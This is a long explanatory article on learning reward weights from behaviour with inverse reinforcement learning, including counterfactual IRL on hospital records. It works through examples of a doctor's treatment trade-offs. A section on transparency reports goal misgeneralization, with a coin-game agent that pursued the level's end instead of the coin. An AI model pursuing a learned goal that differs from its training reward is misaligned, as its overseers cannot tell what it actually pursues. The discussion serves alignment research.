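# Learning reward weights from behaviour with counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning, and whether fixed weights make an agent's objectives transparent

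## What are reward weights, and what would it mean for them to be transparent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In many applications the reward combines several measurable things people care about, such as benefit, harm and cost. Each of these reward components, or features, is multiplied by its own reward weight before they are added together. The weights set how much of one component is worth giving up for some of another.

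Researchers study reward weights for two different purposes. Weights fitted to a hospital's records might show an auditor how its doctors balance the benefits of a treatment against its harms. When engineers instead write the weights down before training and keep them fixed, other people can read what the agent earns reward for, though they may still not know what the trained agent will pursue.

### A doctor's trade-off

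Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, consider a doctor who decides at each visit whether to treat a patient with a tumour. Treatment shrinks the tumour and worsens the side effects. They write the doctor's reward as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × (expected tumour volume) + w₂ × (expected side effects)

Both weights are negative because the doctor wants both quantities to be zero. In the paper's simulations, weights of −0.7 on the tumour and −0.3 on side effects produce a doctor who treats aggressively, and swapping the two weights produces one who treats more gently.

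Suppose, using invented numbers on scales from 0 to 1, that treating would leave the tumour at 0.4 and side effects at 0.6, while waiting would leave them at 0.7 and 0.2. For the aggressive doctor, treating scores −0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.46 and waiting scores −0.55, so the doctor treats. For the gentler doctor, treating scores −0.54 and waiting scores −0.35, so the doctor waits. Both doctors see the same patient and make the same forecasts, so their choices differ only because their weights do.

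Doubling the aggressive doctor's weights to −1.4 and −0.6 changes the scores to −0.92 and −1.10. The gap between them also doubles, but treating still scores higher, as it would for any positive multiplier. (A negative one would reverse the order.) The doctor treats this patient whenever the tumour weight is more than four thirds the size of the side-effect weight, regardless of the weights' overall size. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) express this geometrically. Only the direction of the list of weights matters, so a reward with n weights has n − 1 free quantities. Researchers therefore fix the overall size by convention. Bica and colleagues require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1.

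The units of the components do matter. In the simulation just described, Bica and colleagues divide each component by its range before applying the weights, with upper limits of 50 for tumour volume and 15 for side effects. If both ranges start at zero, the aggressive doctor's weights amount to −0.014 per raw unit of tumour volume and −0.02 per raw unit of side effects. Tumour volume therefore has the larger weight after scaling but the smaller one in raw units, though the doctor's choices are the same. Readers can learn very little from published weights without the scales.

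In general notation, the reward is R = w · φ, where φ (phi) is the list of components, w is the list of weights, and the dot means "multiply each component by its weight and add up the results". This is called a linear reward. A component can itself be a complicated function of the raw measurements, such as one that stays at zero until side effects pass a danger threshold, so a linear reward can still depend on those measurements in nonlinear ways. Shi and Knox defend the linear form partly on grounds of interpretability. Each component makes a separate contribution to the reward, which a reader can inspect without reference to the others.

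### Outcomes of actions that nobody took

The example assumed a forecast for each option. In statistics, a potential outcome is what would happen if someone took a given action, whether or not anyone does. A treated patient's record contains the outcome under treatment, but the outcome under waiting is counterfactual, so an analyst has to estimate it from what happened to other patients. Bica and colleagues use these estimates as the reward components, so φ(h, a) is the expected outcome of action a for a patient with history h, meaning all the measurements and treatments so far. The estimates are reliable only under certain assumptions, including that there is no hidden confounder, which is an unrecorded factor that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome.

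The weights describe doctors' behaviour as if the doctors were trading off forecasts in this way. Bica and colleagues do not claim that doctors do this calculation in their heads. Inferred weights can support a claim about how doctors behave, which is weaker than a claim about their actual reasons.

### From one decision to a whole policy

A course of treatment involves many decisions, and a choice that looks good today may look worse in a month. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. Bica and colleagues ran simulations with γ at 0.99, where a reward ten steps ahead keeps about 90 per cent of its value, and at 0.5, where it keeps about 0.1 per cent. Two doctors with identical weights but different discount factors can therefore treat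 the same patient differently. Bica and colleagues assume that the analyst already knows γ, so the weights they recover depend on that value.

The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that it can expect to collect. With a linear reward, this total takes a convenient form, which Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive in three lines. Write φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ for the components at successive steps and E for the expected value:

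value = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

= E[w · φ₀ + γ w · φ₁ + γ² w · φ₂ + …]

= w · E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] = w · μ

The second line substitutes the linear reward. The third moves w outside the brackets, which is valid because the same weights multiply every term. The quantity left inside, μ (mu), is the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each component under the policy.

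Suppose the invented example has two visits and γ = 0.9. Treating at both visits leaves the tumour at 0.4 and then 0.2, with side effects at 0.6 each time. Waiting at both leaves the tumour at 0.7 and then 0.8, with side effects at 0.2 and then 0.1. The tumour entry of μ for the policy of treating at both visits is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

| Policy | μ, tumour | μ, side effects | Value at weights −0.7, −0.3 | Value at weights −0.3, −0.7 |
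|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat twice | 0.58 | 1.14 | −0.75 | −0.97 |
| Wait twice | 1.42 | 0.29 | −1.08 | −0.63 |

The feature expectations describe the results of a policy, and the weights are how much each result matters. Someone who disagrees with the weights can keep the two middle columns and recompute the values without treating or simulating another patient.

The same formula implies that if a policy's feature expectations are close to the expert's, its value is also close to the expert's, whatever the true weights are (within the cap on their size). Abbeel and Ng built their method on this result, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) concludes that a learner need only match the expert's feature expectations and doesn't need the true weights. That suits an engineer who wants a competent copy of the expert, but it doesn't give an auditor the weights.

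### Choosing weights and inferring them

The direct way to get weights is to choose them in advance, but this is hard. Abbeel and Ng give the example of motorway driving, where a driver balances keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for driving well. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

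Shi and Knox propose a more orderly procedure. The designer first works back from a task to its underlying objectives, then finds measurable components that stand for them, and finally sets the weights by asking a person to compare hypothetical outcomes. In the medical case, a question might be whether a tumour smaller by 0.3 is worth side effects worse by 0.4. A "yes" rules out every combination in which the tumour weight is less than four thirds the size of the side-effect weight. The procedure chooses each new question to cut the remaining range roughly in half, so the number of questions grows little faster than the number of components. However, the paper covers only process and theory, and the method treats each answer as final, so a person who misjudges one comparison may exclude the right weights for good.

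The other way is to infer the weights from what someone does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a policy and finds a reward that would explain it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted both to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain a reward with which to build a capable artificial agent. Any reward that yields good behaviour is enough for building an agent, but understanding the person or animal being observed requires a reward that is approximately right.

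Many IRL methods need to try out candidate policies in the world or in a simulator. This is seldom possible in medicine, where researchers often have only existing records (the batch setting). Bica and colleagues designed counterfactual IRL for this setting, using the estimated outcomes of each possible action as the reward components. They abbreviate it to "CIRL", but those letters more commonly stand for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, so the full names are clearer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human who knows the reward and a robot that does not. Both receive the human's reward, so the human has reason to teach the robot.

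A team can combine inferring and choosing by inferring weights from an expert's behaviour, inspecting them, and then freezing them to train an agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe something close to this, with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the robot acts alone on what it has learned. In their example, a human wants paperclips and staples, with a weight of θ (theta) on each paperclip and 1 − θ on each staple. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

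A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5, so the robot learns only that θ is between 0.5 and 1. If it initially considered every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, its estimate is now 0.75 and it makes 90 paperclips. If θ is really 0.52, the human gets a reward of 46.8 from the paperclips but would have got 50 from the mixed batch. The robot learns nothing more about θ once it acts alone, so freezing the weights preserves the error in its earlier inference.

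### Two senses of "fixed"

The word "fixed" has two meanings in this field. In the first, fixed weights do not change while an agent trains, whether an engineer set them by hand or took them from IRL. The alternative is dynamic weights, which a rule or a learned controller adjusts during training. Fixing the weights is a design decision, and the engineer can check whether the training code keeps them constant.

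In the second sense, the weights are constant over time in the person whose behaviour the analyst observes. This assumption may be false. A doctor might treat aggressively for several years and then, after a run of bad reactions, become more cautious. IRL with a single set of weights will still return one answer for the whole period, which might not describe the doctor at any point in it. Bica and colleagues note that constant weights are standard in the IRL literature, and leave changing weights to future work. Taking w outside the brackets in the derivation of w · μ above also required this assumption.

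Neither sense implies the other. If an engineer infers weights from a doctor whose priorities were shifting and then freezes the weights, the agent will train on constant values that misrepresent those priorities. An engineer can also vary the weights during training even though the people consulted never changed their minds.

### Transparent rewards and transparent objectives

"Transparent" can also mean two things. Reward transparency is a property of the training set-up: people can read what the agent earns reward for. Fixed weights help with this because one list holds for the whole of training, but readers also need the definitions and scales of the components, and the discount factor. Objective transparency means that people can tell what the agent actually pursues once trained, so it concerns the resulting policy.

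An agent can learn a goal that differs from its reward even when the reward is exactly right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a toy example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The agent received reward if and only if it collected the coin, so the reward was easy to read. The agent nevertheless learned to go to the end of the level, which coincided closely with reaching the coin during training but not afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) names this kind of failure, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, despite correct feedback in training.

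*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the base objective from the behavioural objective. The base objective is the criterion used in training, here the weighted reward. The behavioural objective is the reward that perfect IRL would recover from the agent's behaviour. For a hospital's treatment agent, the base objective might be a reward with weights of −0.7 and −0.3, available to anyone who asks. Its behavioural objective is whatever trade-off its decisions reveal once it is treating real patients, and someone has to study those decisions to find it.

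## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn behaviour into weights?

An observer can see an expert's actions and their results, but not the expert's weights. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for weights under which those actions would have been the best available. Ng and Russell begin *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by describing all the rewards that would make a given policy optimal. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every situation, switching to another action once and then returning to the policy would never collect more reward. Each possible switch gives an inequality that the reward must satisfy.

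A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality, because all policies then tie for best. Ng and Russell therefore needed a further preference to choose between the rewards that satisfy the inequalities. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes their solution as an optimisation problem in which the expert's policy must be optimal and the reward must also score as well as possible on certain other properties, such as a wide gap in value between the expert's policy and the next best. The analyst adds this preference to the data, and it affects the resulting weights.

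### The projection algorithm

Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms assume the analyst knows the expert's entire policy. Abbeel and Ng need only the expert's feature expectations μ (the expected discounted total of each component), which they estimate by averaging over demonstrations. The projection method, the simpler of their two algorithms, works as follows.

1. Pick any starting policy and compute its μ. This is the first comparison point.
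2. Subtract the comparison point from the expert's μ, and use the difference as the weights.
3. If the difference is shorter than a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for these weights and compute its μ.
5. Draw a line through the comparison point and the new μ. The point on that line closest to the expert's μ becomes the new comparison point. Return to step 2.

Using the difference as the weights makes sense because it is positive for whatever the expert collects more of than the comparison point, and negative for whatever the expert collects less of. Step 4 is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and it is the step that cannot be done with existing records alone.

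### A worked example

Suppose a doctor can follow one of three treatment policies, with these invented feature expectations for tumour volume and side effects: A = (2, 6), B = (4, 3) and C = (8, 1). A is the most aggressive policy and C the gentlest. The doctor follows B, and the algorithm starts from C.

The first weights are B − C = (4 − 8, 3 − 1) = (−4, 2). The doctor accepts more side effects with B than C would cause, so the algorithm gives side effects a positive weight, as if the doctor wanted them. Under these weights, A scores −4 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 4, B scores −10 and C scores −30, so the algorithm selects A.

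Next comes the projection. The step from C to A is (−6, 5), and the step from C to the doctor's B is (−4, 2). The closest point to B lies a fraction of the way from C to A equal to

[(−6)(−4) + (5)(2)] / [(−6)² + 5²] = 34/61 ≈ 0.56

which puts it at about (4.66, 3.79). This point has a practical meaning. It is what a doctor would collect on average by tossing a weighted coin for each patient at the outset, then following A with probability 0.56 and C otherwise. B does better than this mixture on both counts, with less tumour and fewer side effects. Subtracting gives new weights of about (−0.66, −0.79), which penalise both harms.

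| Weights (tumour, side effects) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, 2 | 4 | −10 | −30 | A |
| −0.66, −0.79 | −6.03 | −4.98 | −6.03 | B |

The algorithm now selects B, which matches the doctor exactly, so the remaining distance is zero and the algorithm stops. Scaling the two weights so that their sizes sum to one gives a tumour weight of 0.45 and a side-effect weight of 0.55.

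Any tumour weight from 1/3 to 0.6 is consistent with the doctor choosing B, so it would be a mistake to report 0.45 as the doctor's weight. If the tumour weight has size a and the side-effect weight has size 1 − a, the total penalties are 6 − 4a for A, 3 + a for B and 1 + 7a for C. B beats A when 3 + a < 6 − 4a, which means a < 0.6, and beats C when 3 + a < 1 + 7a, which means a > 1/3. B ties with C at 1/3 and with A at 0.6. A doctor who cares half as much about the tumour as about side effects could therefore choose B, and so could one who cares one and a half times as much.

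The algorithm returned a tumour weight of 0.45 because the resulting weights are perpendicular to the line between A and C, so A and C tie in the second row of the table. The tumour weight depends on the policies the doctor rejected. If C caused slightly more side effects, at (8, 2), the same procedure would return 0.40, even though the doctor's behaviour would be the same. If the algorithm had started from B, it would have stopped immediately with weights of zero.

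None of this troubles Abbeel and Ng, who want to match the expert's performance and not the expert's weights. They prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and they give a number of demonstrations that is sufficient for a near match. For k components between 0 and 1, a permitted shortfall of ε and a failure probability of δ, that number is

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With two components, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 7,000 demonstrations in the worst case. In their simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more.

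In their driving experiment, one of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm then tried to imitate each style. For the "nice" style, the weights were −0.077 on collisions, 0.032 on the right lane and 0.008 on the middle lane. For the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.234. In another style, the driver stayed off the road on the right, returning only to hit cars in the right lane. The driver spent about 71 per cent of that demonstration off-road on the right and 29 per cent in the right lane, yet the algorithm gave the two nearly equal weights of 0.056 and 0.059. A weight is therefore a poor guide to how much of a component appears in the expert's behaviour.

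Abbeel and Ng say that the weights "generally make intuitive sense", but it is hard to assess them further because the drivers had no written reward to compare them with. In each case, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and then a person chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. The published weights are the ones that produced the chosen policy, so they partly reflect that person's judgement.

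### Experts who make mistakes

In the example, the doctor always follows B. Suppose instead that the doctor follows B with 70 of 100 patients, A with 20 and C with 10. The doctor's average μ is then (4.0, 3.4). B has the same tumour total and fewer side effects, so no weights that penalise both harms can make this average the best available result.

The projection method is a poor way to find weights in this case. It selects A and then B, as before, but its third set of weights is about (−0.16, 0.08), which rewards side effects again. It can still match the doctor's totals by mixing A, B and C at random, but as the match improves, the weights shrink towards zero and their direction loses its meaning.

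Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with mistakes by making behaviour probabilistic. They consider trajectories, meaning complete sequences of situations and actions, and assume that

probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(w · f)

where f is the trajectory's total for each component. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.72. Many probability distributions would match the expert's average totals. This one has the greatest entropy, which means that it adds no preference between trajectories beyond what the match requires.

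The analyst then finds the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable. Each step adjusts the weights by the expert's average totals minus the totals that the current weights predict. This resembles Abbeel and Ng's update, but it compares the expert with a whole distribution of behaviour.

We can apply this to the doctor by treating each of the three policies as a single trajectory. B is 3.5 times as common as A, so its reward must be higher by log 3.5, or 1.25. It is seven times as common as C, so its reward must be higher by log 7, or 1.95. Solving the two equations gives weights of about (−1.04, −1.11), or a tumour weight of 0.48 after scaling. The doctor's mistakes let us narrow the range of possible weights to one number. The doctor mistakenly chooses A more often than C, which suggests that A is the closer second choice and that the tumour therefore matters somewhat more.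 If the mistakes had been split equally between A and C, the tumour weight would have been 0.45.

The overall size of the weights now matters too, which it didn't when the doctor was assumed always to choose the best option. Larger weights in the same proportion describe a more consistent doctor. If the doctor always follows B, then for any tumour weight strictly between 1/3 and 0.6, increasing both weights by the same factor always improves the fit, so no weights fit best. The analyst has to add something, such as a penalty on large weights, which then partly determines the result.

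Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as more than 300,000 segments and described each route by 22 components, including miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. They discarded about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then fitted the weights on a fifth of the remaining trips and predicted the routes of the others.

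On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for the route with the shortest expected travel time and 77.7 per cent for the best competing inverse method. The improvement over the competing method is small but statistically significant. These results test only how well the method predicts routes. They cannot show that it recovered the drivers' true weights, because nobody knew what those were.

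The formula above suits settings where each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road map. When outcomes are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, which would be a large assumption in medicine. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, lets each choice depend only on what has already happened. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

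### A distribution over weights

Instead of settling on one set of weights, an analyst can keep all the plausible ones and attach a probability to each. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the reward before seeing any behaviour. Each observed action then updates it. They assume that

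probability of action a in situation s ∝ exp(α × Q(s, a))

where Q is the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The number α expresses how much confidence the analyst has in the expert's ability to choose well. At α = 0 the expert picks at random, and as α grows the expert almost always picks the best action.

For the doctor who always follows B, suppose the analyst treats the choice of policy as one action and initially considers every tumour weight from 0 to 1 equally likely. If α is extremely large, the updated distribution is flat between 1/3 and 0.6 and zero elsewhere, with a mean of 0.47, because the choices show only that the weight lies in that range. With α = 1 and ten observed choices of B, about 88.5 per cent of the probability lies in that range, with the rest on either side, and the mean is still about 0.47.

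With α fixed at 1, after thousands of observations in which the doctor always chooses B, the distribution narrows around a single tumour weight near 0.47. But a doctor with that weight and α = 1 would choose B only about half the time, so choosing B every time is evidence that the assumed α is wrong. An analyst who fixes α too low can get a very precise estimate that the behaviour does not support.

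Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under a prior that favours values near zero. This makes the added preference an explicit assumption that a critic can dispute. Ramachandran and Amir recommend reporting the mean of the distribution over rewards, because the distribution may peak at several quite different rewards and the highest peak may not be typical. For someone auditing a doctor, the spread of the distribution matters at least as much as its mean.

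They compared the two methods on random simulated problems with between 10 and 1,000 situations. The simulated experts were imperfect. One had stopped learning before reaching the best policy, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards, and the policies derived from them performed better. Because the researchers had generated the rewards, they could compare the estimates with them directly, which was not possible in the taxi study.

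Ziebart and colleagues object to assigning probabilities action by action. Suppose three routes between two places are equally good. At the first junction, one road is route 3, and the other later divides into routes 1 and 2. A model that compares actions gives each road at the junction a probability of 50 per cent, so route 3 gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. A model that compares whole trajectories gives each route a probability of one third. An analyst who uses the wrong model may infer a preference for some routes when the difference is due only to the layout of the roads.

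### Inferring weights over named values

The components so far have been physical quantities, but some researchers now use the same mathematics for objectives such as safety, fairness or sustainability. They model the problem as a multi-objective Markov decision process, in which each action earns a list of rewards, one for each objective. They represent a person's priorities as a list of weights over the objectives.

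Comparisons between policies also provide evidence about those weights. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) models a person who compares two policies and prefers the one with the higher weighted total. In the doctor's case, preferring B to A rules out tumour weights above 0.6, and preferring B to C rules out those below 1/3, so these two answers add nothing to what the doctor's own choice of B already shows. Asking the doctor to compare A with C is more useful, because A is better only if the tumour weight is above 5/11 (about 0.45), so either answer removes about half the remaining range. Watching the doctor would not reveal this preference, because a consistent doctor follows neither A nor C.

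Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn from both comparisons and observed behaviour. They first learn what each value means in a given setting, which they call its grounding. For each value separately, a neural network learns a reward from pairs of trajectories labelled with how much better one serves that value than the other. They then use a form of maximum-entropy IRL to infer from an agent's behaviour how it weights the values. They require the weights to be positive, which rules out a first guess like the one that rewarded side effects.

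The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building and balances professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, against proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger. The simulation has 1,200 states and seven actions. The networks learned from 10,000 pairs of trajectories, and the learned values ranked new pairs correctly more than 98 per cent of the time. For six agents with different priorities, the inferred weights were almost exact. For example, the method inferred weights of 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent whose true weights were 0.2 and 0.8.

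Roadworld uses 714 segments of the Shanghai road network. Agents choose routes by sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The learned policies reproduced every agent's routes exactly, apart from ties, but some of the learned weights were far from the agents' actual weights.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Random pairs of trajectories ranked correctly |
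|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The agent in the first row gives no weight to sustainability, but the method inferred some weight for it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together across the network, so the method can shift weight from one to the other without changing the chosen routes. The method ranked 5 per cent of pairs wrongly, which shows that the difference between the true and inferred weights is real, even though it never affected which route the agent took.

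The agents' consistency probably contributed as well. Roadworld agents always take a best route, so their choices are consistent with a range of weights, like those of the doctor who always follows B. Firefighters agents choose at random, with better actions more likely. Their less favoured actions therefore carry information about the weights, as the doctor's mistakes did, and the inference method interprets them correctly because it assumes the same procedure that the simulation uses to generate them. People's mistakes may follow a different pattern.

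Because the researchers had built the agents, they calculated directly from each agent's policy how often it would take each action. An analyst in the field would have to estimate this from a limited sample of behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to test the method on real records of sequential decisions. They also assume that everyone in a society means roughly the same thing by each value and that agents act mainly on their values, with other needs and goals only breaking ties.

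## How does counterfactual IRL work, and how well has it recovered weights?

Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm chooses a set of weights, finds the best policy for them, and computes that policy's feature expectations. A researcher with a simulator can do the last step by running the policy many times and averaging the results. This isn't possible with only hospital records, because they show what happened under the doctors' policy and nobody can go back and treat the same patients differently. Counterfactual IRL, which Bica and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021, uses forecasts to estimate the feature expectations instead.

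### Why records alone are not enough

The doctors' own feature expectations are easy to estimate by averaging over their patients. It is harder to estimate them for any other policy. For example, if doctors treat nearly all patients whose tumours are growing, the records contain almost no patients with untreated, growing tumours, but a policy of waiting would produce many.

*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) partly solves this problem. The total of a component from now on equals the amount collected now plus the discounted total from the next step on. A neural network can therefore learn feature expectations from recorded steps without a simulator, just as other networks learn total rewards. But all the recorded steps come from the doctors. When a candidate policy differs greatly from theirs, few recorded steps resemble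 what it would do, and errors in the estimates spread from one step to another. Bica and colleagues call this the cold-start problem.

Lee and colleagues avoid it by starting IRL from a policy already close to the doctors' own. They first train a separate network to imitate the doctors, predicting both the doctor's next action and the patient's next measurements. IRL then starts from that network's policy and uses its internal activity as the reward components.

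A test of the method used records from 17,898 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a freely accessible intensive-care database. The method had to infer the reward behind doctors' doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each patient had 46 measurements and attributes in every four-hour window, and there were five dose levels. The method did not converge without the imitation stage. With that stage included, the final policy's first choice matched the doctor's dose 79 per cent of the time, compared with 39 and 36 per cent for two earlier batch-data methods given the same starting point, and 20 per cent for random choice.

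The imitation network alone matched 80 per cent of the doctors' actions. Lee and colleagues reply that imitation gives no reward, so finding a reward that reproduces the same behaviour is a further result. That is fair, but the search began from a policy that already agreed with the doctors, so the final agreement is weak evidence that this reward is the right one.

The reward is also hard to read, because its components are unnamed quantities inside a network. Lee and colleagues instead plotted the total reward against individual vital signs. The plots showed, for example, a penalty for giving no drug when blood pressure was low, and clinical experts found the patterns sensible. An auditor still couldn't use the plots to list what the doctors care about and how much. Bica and colleagues also object that the method uses only a patient's current measurements, while doctors usually respond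 to how those measurements have changed.

### Forecasting the action not taken

Counterfactual IRL uses forecasts of named measurements as its reward components. The definition is

φ(h, a) = E[Yₜ₊₁[a] | h]

Here h is the patient's history up to visit t, and Yₜ₊₁[a] is what the measurements would be at the next visit if the doctor took action a. E[… | h] is the average over patients with that history. If the measurements are tumour volume and side effects, φ has two components, and each weight applies to something a doctor would recognise. The forecast covers only the next visit, so later effects of a treatment enter the total through the components at later visits.

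A separate forecasting model supplies φ, and the rest of the method treats it as a black box. Training that model on records is difficult because doctors do not assign treatments at random. Suppose that 100 patients have growing tumours and 100 have stable ones, and doctors treat 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. These are invented average tumour volumes at the next visit:

| Patients | Treated | Untreated |
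|---|---|---|
| Growing tumour | 0.6 (80 patients) | 0.8 (20 patients) |
| Stable tumour | 0.2 (20 patients) | 0.4 (80 patients) |
| Everyone, simple average | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Everyone, reweighted | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Treatment lowers tumour volume by 0.2 in both groups, yet the treated patients have larger tumours on average, because doctors mostly treated the patients who were already doing badly. A model trained on these averages would predict that treatment makes tumours grow. Growth is a confounder, since it affects both the treatment and the outcome. Over a course of treatment it is a time-dependent confounder, because growth at one visit affects the next treatment and is partly a result of earlier treatments.

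One correction is to reweight the patients. Each patient's weight is the overall probability of the treatment they received, divided by the probability of that treatment given their history. A treated patient with a growing tumour has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a treated patient with a stable tumour has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each of the four groups then counts as 50 patients, and the averages in the last row show the true difference of 0.2.

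The forecasting model needs these weights because long medical histories hardly ever match exactly, so it has to generalise from one patient to another instead of comparing only patients with identical histories. Without the weights, it will tend to fit best where doctors followed their usual practice, because that is where the data are plentiful.

Bica and colleagues use a different correction, a balanced representation from an existing model, the Counterfactual Recurrent Network. The network processes a patient's visits in order and compresses them into a summary, a short list of numbers. *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series* (2024) describes its two training objectives. The first is to predict the recorded outcomes accurately. The second uses gradient reversal to make the summary worse at predicting which treatment the doctor chose.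 Treated and untreated patients then look alike in the summary, so the model can compare them. The two objectives can conflict. For example, tumour growth helps predict both the treatment and the outcome, so removing all information about it would make the outcome predictions worse.

Bica and colleagues tried various settings of the network and kept the one with the smallest error in predicting recorded outcomes for patients held back from training. This is a sensible check, but on real records it can cover only the actions that doctors took.

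### The assumptions behind the forecasts

Both corrections depend on three assumptions:

- **Consistency.** If the doctor takes action a, the recorded measurements at the next visit are the potential outcome Yₜ₊₁[a].
- **Overlap.** After any history, every action has some chance of being taken.
- **No hidden confounders.** Among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice is independent of the potential outcomes.

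Together they turn a quantity that nobody can observe into one that an analyst can estimate:

E[Yₜ₊₁[a] | h] = E[Yₜ₊₁[a] | h, doctor took a]

= E[recorded next measurements | h, doctor took a]

The first line assumes no hidden confounders. If the choice of action is independent of the potential outcomes, patients who received action a are representative of everyone with that history. The second line uses consistency. Overlap ensures that some patients with that history could have received action a, so the average on the right is defined.

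Bica and colleagues say that these assumptions are standard in causal inference and do not constrain the IRL part of the method. But overlap does restrict which experts an analyst can study. A doctor who always took the best action would leave no evidence about the alternatives, so the method needs doctors who sometimes choose differently for patients with the same history. In maximum-entropy IRL, a doctor's less favoured choices also helped to narrow the range of possible weights. An analyst cannot confirm from the records alone that there are no hidden confounders, because any such confounders would be missing from the records.

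### From forecasts to weights

The algorithm starts with random weights and repeats the cycle of the projection method. It uses the forecasts to find the best policy for each set of weights and to measure that policy's feature expectations.

To find the policy, Bica and colleagues use Q-learning, which estimates the Q of Bayesian IRL (the total reward from taking an action and acting optimally afterwards) for each history h and action a. The algorithm takes a recorded history and an action, which need not be the one the doctor chose, and forecasts the next measurements. It adds the action and the forecast to the history to make a new history, h′. The update is

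Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α × [R(h, a) + γ × (highest Q available after h′) − Q(h, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the current estimate and one that looks a step further ahead. The learning rate α is the fraction of this difference each update closes. After many updates, the policy is to take whichever action has the highest Q.

Counterfactual μ-learning then measures this policy. It works in the same way, but keeps a running total for each component where Q-learning keeps one for the whole reward:

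μ(h, a) ← μ(h, a) + α × [φ(h, a) + γ × μ(h′, a′) − μ(h, a)]

Here a′ is the action the policy would take after h′. Suppose the forecast for treating a patient is 0.4 for the tumour and 0.6 for side effects, and the current estimates are (1.0, 2.0) for μ(h, a) and (1.2, 2.4) for μ(h′, a′). With γ = 0.9, looking one step ahead gives 0.4 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.48 for the tumour and 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.76 for side effects. With α = 0.1, the estimate of μ(h, a) moves a tenth of the way towards these values, to (1.048, 2.076). When training ends, the algorithm computes the policy's feature expectations by averaging μ over the patients' first recorded visits, using the action the policy would take at each visit.

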